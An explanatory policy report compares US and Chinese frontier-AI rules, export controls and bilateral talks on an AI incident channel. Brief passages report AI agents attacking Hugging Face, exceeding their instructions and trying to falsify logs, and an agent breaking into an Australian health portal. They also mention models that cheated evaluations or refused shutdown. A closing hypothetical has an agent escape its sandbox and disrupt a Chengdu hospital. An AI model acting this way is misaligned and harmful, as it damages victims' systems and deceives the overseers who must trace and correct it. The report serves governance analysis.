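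When rules do delay American development, the delay can be compared with China's lag behind the United States, which was four to eight months on most broad tests in 2026. The table is based on the worst case for the United States, in which American progress stops completely for the stated time while China continues at full speed.

| Length of delay | In months | Share of a 4-month lag | Share of an 8-month lag |
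|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's waiting period) | 0.5 | 12% | 6% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 1.4 | 35% | 17% |
| 60 days (proposed waiting period) | 2.0 | 49% | 25% |
| 90 days (proposed waiting period) | 3.0 | 74% | 37% |
| One year | 12 | 300% | 150% |
| Two years | 24 | 600% | 300% |

Amodei put American developers' lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a single two-week pause uses up at most about a tenth of it. He called six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker, but mainly because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

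Repeated delays can add up if a developer has to pause work on its next model during each one. Suppose a rule holds each new model for two weeks before release. If work on the next model continues, every release comes two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If that work has to wait, a developer producing four generations a year would lose eight weeks a year, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over two years.

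Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and systems able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because more generations of models would have gone through the waiting period by then. A 14-day period would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay slows progress by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

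These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that AI will soon do much of its own research. But the upper end of the 60-to-90-day estimate is longer than the shortest measured lags. If China were only four months behind and didn't slow down, a mandatory waiting period could end the US lead. Opponents of that proposal have a much better case than opponents of the state laws.

The argument from competition with China is strongest against a long slowdown by one country. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose American developers would reach such a level in 12 months and Chinese developers in 18. If only the Americans slow down, Chinese developers still reach it in 18 months, so the world gains at most six months, however long the Americans wait. A country that slows down alone can gain no more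 time than its lead, and the American lead is four to eight months on current measurements.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead. Anthropic has argued that stopping Chinese access to American chips and models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover the year or two he wants. But chip controls work slowly, adding a little under two months to the lead each year in the earlier example. At that rate, a six-month lead would take more than three years to reach 12 months, while Amodei expects serious danger in six to 12 months. Measures against distillation could work faster.

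Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same shortage of time. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so the two countries would need an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. It could pause briefly and stay ahead, but it might lose its lead during a long negotiation.

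### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The calculation so far assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed. They may not be able to, because some of that speed comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. Chinese developers distill American models and copy proven methods, and they can buy training data for much less a few months after it first goes on sale.

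The article estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation. The estimate relies on work by IFP, a Washington think tank, which found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation closes about half of it. The rough formula relating compute to time, used earlier for export controls, gives a similar lead of about 14 and a half months.

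The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. With the six-to-one ratio of infrastructure investment, the same formula gives just over nine months, close to Tom's Hardware's projection without distillation. The benefit of following could therefore range from two or three months to about seven.

How much China would slow down also depends on what the American companies delay. If they hold finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to copy, and the true gap between the two countries' models might stay the same or widen. But the American companies would still have the more dangerous models in-house, where a model could escape control or be stolen. For this reason, the ChinaTalk article doesn't count release delays as pacing.

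Limits on training compute do slow the development of new capabilities, which reduces the American lead. By the same formula, an American developer that permanently gave up half of its compute would lose about three and a half months. ChinaTalk expects the United States to stay ahead under such limits, partly because Chinese developers are short of chips.

If American companies stopped development but left their current models on sale, Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they caught up. At their present speed, that might take about seven months. After that they would have nobody to follow, and further progress would be slower and more expensive. The 13 or 14 months is therefore an upper limit on how long a complete American halt could last before China caught up, and the real figure is probably well below it.

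American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from copying them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about nine times the total for all the campaigns it had reported in February. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, leaving more time for safety work.

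China's reaction to Amodei's essay gives no sign that its developers would choose to slow down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times suspected a plan to hold back China's AI industry and accused Amodei of trying to shut the country out of global AI governance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, said the talk of runaway AI gave American companies an excuse for failing to turn huge investments into an overwhelming advantage.

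These comments appeared in state media and are not formal government policy, but they fit Mint's report that Chinese developers and regulators don't intend to slow down while they are behind. Amodei's plan gives grounds for the suspicion, because he asks China to accept limits after the United States has spent three to five years weakening China. But Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, so Ma's prediction was too cynical about at least one company.

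### What is the lead worth?

A rule that shortens the American lead could still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the lost time. A two-week delay, for example, would use up about 8% of a six-month lead. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm prevented or the value of the lost weeks. The value of those weeks depends largely on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became so powerful that none of those things mattered, he argues, there would be little reason to assume that the United States could still control its own systems. People who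 argue for speed because future AI will be enormously powerful therefore have at least as much reason to want it tested.

The harms are easier to describe. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but it showed that an American developer could lose control of its agents during a test. A lead over China would not prevent another such accident, and rushing makes one more likely.

Some safety rules also protect the lead directly. California requires large developers to explain how they keep unreleased models from being stolen. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly meant to make its next model harder to steal, and the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. A Chinese spy who copied the parameters of the best American model could erase the lead in a day, so a few weeks spent on security could easily save more time than they take.

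The Trump administration has already accepted a longer interruption than most of these rules would cause. Its licence order in June made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers for 19 days because of a security concern. Officials evidently thought that a risk from an American model could justify withholding it, even with China a few months behind.

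## What rules do Chinese frontier developers face?

Chinese developers face more legal requirements before a public launch than American ones, so the common American claim that they work without comparable restrictions is wrong. But most of the Chinese requirements concern what a model tells its users. China has few binding rules on severe risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and even California's modest law goes further on these risks.

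| Document | Main subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (August 2023) | Content, training data, registration | Binding |
| Labelling measures (September 2025) | Marking AI-made text, images, sound and video | Binding |
| Measures on human-like services (July 2026) | AI companions and characters | Binding |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Sending listed technology abroad | Binding |
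| Export bans and licences (October 2026) | The same technology | Draft |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Nearly every kind of AI risk | Recommendations |
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | Testing, security and transparency | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (July 2026) | Severe risks | Voluntary |

### From training to public release

The main regulator of Chinese AI developers is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. The 2023 generative AI measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without asking the CAC.

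Chinese frontier developers must get their training data lawfully. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration proposed more detailed rules, which ITHome reprinted. Under these rules, a developer could train on data that it had lawfully collected, bought or licensed. If some of the data later turned out to break the rules, the developer would face the legal consequences but could keep its rights in the model. That is generous, because it is hard to remove particular data from a trained model.

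The company may also need an ethics review, which is the closest the process comes to a check on development itself. Draft rules from August 2025 would require outside experts to review some projects, including work on steering public opinion and on highly autonomous decision-making, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The second category could cover some AI agents.

Before launch, the company has to assess the model's security and register it with the CAC. The law requires this of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. A February 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks under five headings: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000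 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions about subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid every sensitive topic.

A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking, because they mostly measure the content of its answers rather than its capabilities.

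The measures call registration a filing, but a company can't lawfully launch without it, so The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reasonably describes the system as a licensing regime. Baidu announced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. Chinese developers now release new versions so often that the process can't add many months to every update. An American company could launch the same chatbot without registering it or having its political answers tested.

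The authorities enforce these rules. A national campaign in 2025 targeted unregistered models, among other abuses. Mondaq reports that by that June, large platforms and AI services in Shanghai had removed or blocked more than 820,000 items and taken down over 2,700 AI agents. The city's regulator also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app with virtual characters, over vulgar content.

Once the chatbot is public, the company must label its output. Since September 2025, it has had to include both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. More than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance have tested whether they can recognise one another's hidden labels.

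The company also has to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases to the provincial regulator within four hours. Under Chinese guidance for generative AI, serious incidents include grave breaches of core socialist values and large data leaks, which companies should report immediately if, for instance, more than 10,000 users are affected. California usually allows 15 days, but its law covers catastrophic risks, so the two deadlines mostly apply to different events.

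Measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 add further duties for chatbots that have a personality or offer emotional companionship. AI日报, a Chinese news digest, reports that the measures separate companions from ordinary tools and that security assessments and algorithm filings have become standard. On 15 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew their agent features. Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots, so Chinese regulators are evidently willing to make a leading developer give up a popular product.

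### What China does about severe risks

Little of China's AI law concerns severe risks, as a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference shows. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a summit hosted by the Chinese government. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the report, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Chinese measures on generative services, labelling and human-like interaction, along with policy guidance on agents from May 2026. It mentions no Chinese law that requires tests for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law that supports AI development and stresses ethics and risk assessment, but only in general terms.

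The most important official document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026.

OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that the framework's first version concentrated on risks within AI systems and in their use, version 2.0 added indirect harms such as job losses, and version 3.0 has separate sections on agents and robots. Version 3.0 also discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused commands to shut down, and it sorts risks into five grades. Under this version, operators should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and require a person to approve dangerous operations. When they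 retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. These are practical precautions against agents that exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face.

The framework also covers ideological security and the way recommendation systems narrow what people read. It classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk within AI itself. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain this breadth. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first in his list of six AI risks and cyberattack second, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He cited Anthropic's Mythos and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 as signs that AI was changing cyberattack and defence.

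No company has to follow the framework. China's foreign ministry said the framework sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). OhmyNews expects its contents to pass into national standards and then into rules for each industry. The content tests are a precedent, since they began as a technical document without the force of law, but companies had to comply because the CAC judged registrations by them. If the CAC started asking for hacking or biology tests at registration, China could have mandatory severe-risk testing without passing a new law.

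In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have people attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about risks. Earlier that year, Z.ai had joined American developers in the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit. The Seoul commitments went further on severe risks, because each signatory promised to define the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. Nobody can enforce either set of commitments in court.

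The closest Chinese equivalent to an American developer's safety policy is a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The first version, from July 2025, sets two thresholds for each severe risk. Models that cross the yellow line need stronger safeguards, and those that cross the red line should not be deployed. That summer the laboratory tested Chinese and American models for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and other dangers. It found none past a red line but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. In July 2026 the two organisations published version 2.0, which binds only those who choose to adopt it.

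China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no large testing staff of its own. It can't compel developers to hand over models before release. CAISI and UK AISI also depend largely on developers' cooperation for early access, but they regularly publish results for named models, including Chinese ones.

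### What developers publish about dangerous capabilities

Unlike California law, Chinese law does not require developers to publish a report with each frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long reports with most of their major models, describing tests for hacking, help with biological weapons and, in many cases, attempts to escape human control. The reports that Chinese developers do publish usually focus on performance. Moonshot's benchmarks for Kimi K3, for example, left out cybersecurity and biology, and the public learned from British and American government testers how well K3 could hack.

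Some Chinese developers do test their models for safety. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* included safety tests and warned that users could remove the model's protections by training it further. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, so it must have tested for that. Colville's October 2026 newsletter *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing. Some companies may test more than they publish, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

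Stanford's 2026 AI Index makes a broader comparison, but American companies don't do very well in it either. According to the summary in Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), nearly all leading developers reported how capable their models were, but few reported results on fairness and safety benchmarks. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only model with a published score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

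Those results support the view that the most open developers on safety are American, but they are weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. A model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still have the knowledge to help an attacker who gets around the refusals. American developers are also not all open. xAI's Grok 3 scored 14 out of 100 on an index of general transparency covered in the same summary, against an average of 40. The clearest difference on severe risks is therefore between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one side and most other developers, American or Chinese, on the other.

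### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer cannot check that copy's requests and answers, block suspicious users, or fix or withdraw the copy, as the developer of a closed model can. DeepSeek's own app deletes some politically sensitive answers after the model has started writing them, but a downloaded copy has no such filter unless the person running it adds one.

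The only safeguards that come with a model's weights are those the developer trained into it, such as refusing to help with weapons. A user can remove them by training the model a little more on examples of obedient answers. This reduces refusals but leaves the model's knowledge in place, so it takes far fewer resources than building a dangerous model from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task. They add that licence terms are hard to enforce, citing the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models despite a licence prohibiting it.

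China's 2023 measures cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that they pay little attention to testing for unexpected abilities. The Cyberspace Administration of China can order a company to close its chatbot in China, but it has no power over a copy of an open model running in Brazil. There, the model's ability to help with a cyberattack would matter far more than its compliance with China's political content rules.

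Most useful precautions therefore have to come before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how harmful the model becomes after someone deliberately removes its refusals, or release the model in stages. The World Internet Conference recommends staging releases according to a model's abilities and the risk of misuse, and keeping records of who adapts and redistributes it. Users who intend harm are unlikely to keep such records. A delay is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws that the model finds. Z.ai's two-week delay may have helped a few of them, but many organisations take longer to install updates.

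Other countries haven't solved this problem either. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that only five had stable arrangements for data, supply chains and open models, five for limiting how risky systems are deployed, and six for reporting incidents. The researchers relied on public documents, so their scores reflect whether arrangements exist on paper more than whether they work.

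### The export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. It was the government's first proposal for legal controls specifically on frontier models. The proposal would ban exports of six of the technologies and require licences for the other 17. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, says the bans and licences were still a draft in mid-November, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies applied immediately. The duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners and transferring control to a foreign owner, even if the deal began before 16 October.

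A frontier model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten. The compute threshold is almost the same as California's. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had used more than about a fifth of the threshold in training compute.

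The parameter threshold matters more because Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model that has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid this threshold by building slightly smaller models. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid because it covers use, safety and training efficiency as well as performance, but it is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking.

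The proposed export bans come closer to addressing severe risks than any earlier Chinese rule on AI. According to Colville, they cover systems that are highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping from isolated test environments or copying themselves. None of the AI categories he lists concerns biological weapons, although the biomedical part of the proposal would ban exports of some technology for handling pathogens. The commerce ministry said one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). But an export ban doesn't require developers to test their models, and it doesn't stop anyone from using a dangerous system inside China.

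The rules may not restrict open-weight releases much either. China's Ministry of Commerce says it would license open releases automatically, and that technology already in the public domain would need no licence. Developers therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. In the first week, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad, according to a state media account reported in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Colville asks whether the system will just be extra paperwork or a new way to control open models. So far it looks like paperwork, though it also gives the government advance notice of what companies plan to release.

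Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an app or a programming interface, because the ministry doesn't count remote use as an export. The American order on Fable 5 in June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of a model whose weights had never left the company. China's approach is better suited to developers that publish their weights, since a dangerous model can only be stopped before anyone downloads it. To screen models for safety, officials would have to ask for test results before approving a release, and the proposed automatic licences leave them little opportunity to do so.

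## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In 2024 they also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit what their developers may build, and neither government can inspect the other's data centres or unreleased models. American officials say the two presidents agreed to more in November 2026, but the Chinese account of that meeting doesn't support the officials' stronger claims.

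| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | American account only | Chinese account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI risks | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | – | – |
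| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific measure on AI | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a senior Chinese diplomat chaired the meeting with officials from the State Department and the White House's National Security Council. Each side explained its view of the risks and its rules. China argued that the United Nations should lead on AI governance and complained about American restrictions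 on its AI industry. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI. The two governments issued separate accounts and held no second round before Biden left office.

The statement on nuclear weapons came from Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included it in their accounts, so it has a firmer basis than most of what followed. It was also easy to agree to, because neither country wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. The statement doesn't cover AI in early-warning systems, which could falsely report an attack and lead a human to order a launch.

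President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes the two leaders' main shared aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Chinese officials also use. Fudan University (2026) says the summit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels for consultation would achieve.

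On 21 July, Reuters revealed plans for a new AI dialogue between the United States and China (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries. But the United States also had a more immediate reason, because an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month had shown American officials that an accident might cross a border.

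### The September agreement

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after several on trade. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva.

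Putting trade negotiators in charge of the AI talks has advantages, because He Lifeng and Scott Bessent meet often and have their presidents' confidence. But they also negotiate over tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay talks on safety, and either side could demand a trade concession in return for cooperating on AI.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Late on 25 September the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

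| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
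| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two texts cover the same technology, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. If it meant only AI far more capable than any human, there would be nothing to report through the channel, because no such system exists.

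The difference in timing matters slightly more. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. A meeting in late November satisfies the Chinese wording, but it satisfies the American wording only if "by November" includes November.

The two texts otherwise match, and both commit the countries to little. Exchanging views doesn't require either country to change anything. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the offices that would run the channel. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military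 crisis communications.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out American hopes for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

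Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

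The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails. It attributes to Xi alone the call for the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times (2026) that officials should now carry out what the presidents had settled in Beijing and Washington, which also suggests that China did not think the Shenzhen meeting had produced a new AI deal.

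The American evidence consists of spoken remarks. At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These remarks suggest that the presidents liked the idea of common rules but had not yet worked them out. They show a real change in Trump's position, since he was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but they don't establish an agreed minimum.

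Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview the same day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first standard would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the second covers only major actions, so an officer could approve an operation and leave hundreds of drones to choose targets within it. The opening sentence of Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports only the second standard.

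The narrower reading fits what the American military is doing. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and he is unlikely to have done so if he expected a person to approve every shot. Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control and nothing about military decisions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), as of 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Monitoring would be very hard because a weapon that waits for a human's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

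### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two governments had planned a meeting of officials, separate from the presidents' conversation. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that they had confirmed the meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism. Their teams had met in person and online to discuss the agenda and attendees. Whether the meeting took place, who took part and what came of it remain unconfirmed.

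The presidents discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit in November, which could count as the promised exchange. But they had an hour for all topics, including trade, Iran and Taiwan, which left no time for the questions that officials needed to settle.

The best indication of what those questions were comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account with links to China's state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September, so the two sides had left the details for November. Yuyuan Tantian proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report. It also said the talks should give China a full part and let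 more countries be heard.

### How an incident channel would work

The planned channel has to begin with domestic reporting, because a government may know nothing about an AI incident until a company tells it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared the channel, connected governments that already knew what their own forces were doing.

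China's rules require cybersecurity incidents to be reported quickly enough for the channel, but they were not designed for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. American state laws were written for such events, but the reports go to state officials and may take days. A federal duty to report within a day would suit the channel much better.

The governments would also need a common threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials may overlook an important one among the trivial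 ones. Officials using Chan's threshold might wait for proof of harm until the warning was no longer useful.

As a sensible compromise, technical staff could exchange routine notices about any break-in and use an urgent procedure for hospitals, power grids and similar targets. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A government has good reason to report an accident but almost none to report its own attack, so the channel will mostly be useful for accidents.

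Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within its existing AI safety institutions. The American staff could work within CAISI. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which can give orders to companies, may be a better choice than the AI Safety and Development Association. The two offices should also practise using the line between them. A working line does not guarantee an answer, as China's defence minister showed in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

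Triolo adds that the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning has to explain how the agent got in, which may reveal a software flaw that the other country's spies could exploit. Companies won't want to give a foreign government details of their models either. The two governments could agree to share only what the victim needs to stop the damage, and to use it for nothing else.

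### Example: an AI agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment. The agent uses a stolen password to enter the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it copies files and overloads the booking system, forcing the hospital to postpone operations. Eight hours later, the company notices the unusual traffic, shuts the agent down and works out where it has been. Such a case is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals.

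The company's legal duties would be unclear. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and can also count if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Postponed operations might meet neither condition. For the channel to work, the company would need a clear duty to tell the federal government, probably on the same day.

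American officials would then decide whether the incident met the threshold. It would meet Triolo's trigger as soon as they knew that the agent had entered the network. To apply Chan's, they would have to find out how badly the hospital was affected, which they could do most easily by asking China.

The American office would send its Chinese counterpart a short written message identifying the hospital, the time of the break-in, the password the agent used and the computers it reached. The office would add that the company had stopped the agent and that the US government had not been involved. It would not need to share the model's parameters or how the company trained it. Chinese officials would alert the hospital, which could change its passwords and look for anything the agent had left behind. The officials would then reply with what they had found, including any sign that the agent was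 still running.

Without the message, the hospital's technicians would see an attack coming from American computers. Chinese security officials might reasonably suspect American intelligence and retaliate. Eight hours already gives them a long time to reach that conclusion, so early detection by the company matters at least as much as a fast connection between the governments.

The message could not prove that the attack was an accident, and a government could use the same words to disguise a deliberate one. The company's logs would help support its account. But VOA reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. Investigators would therefore want records from systems that the agent couldn't reach.

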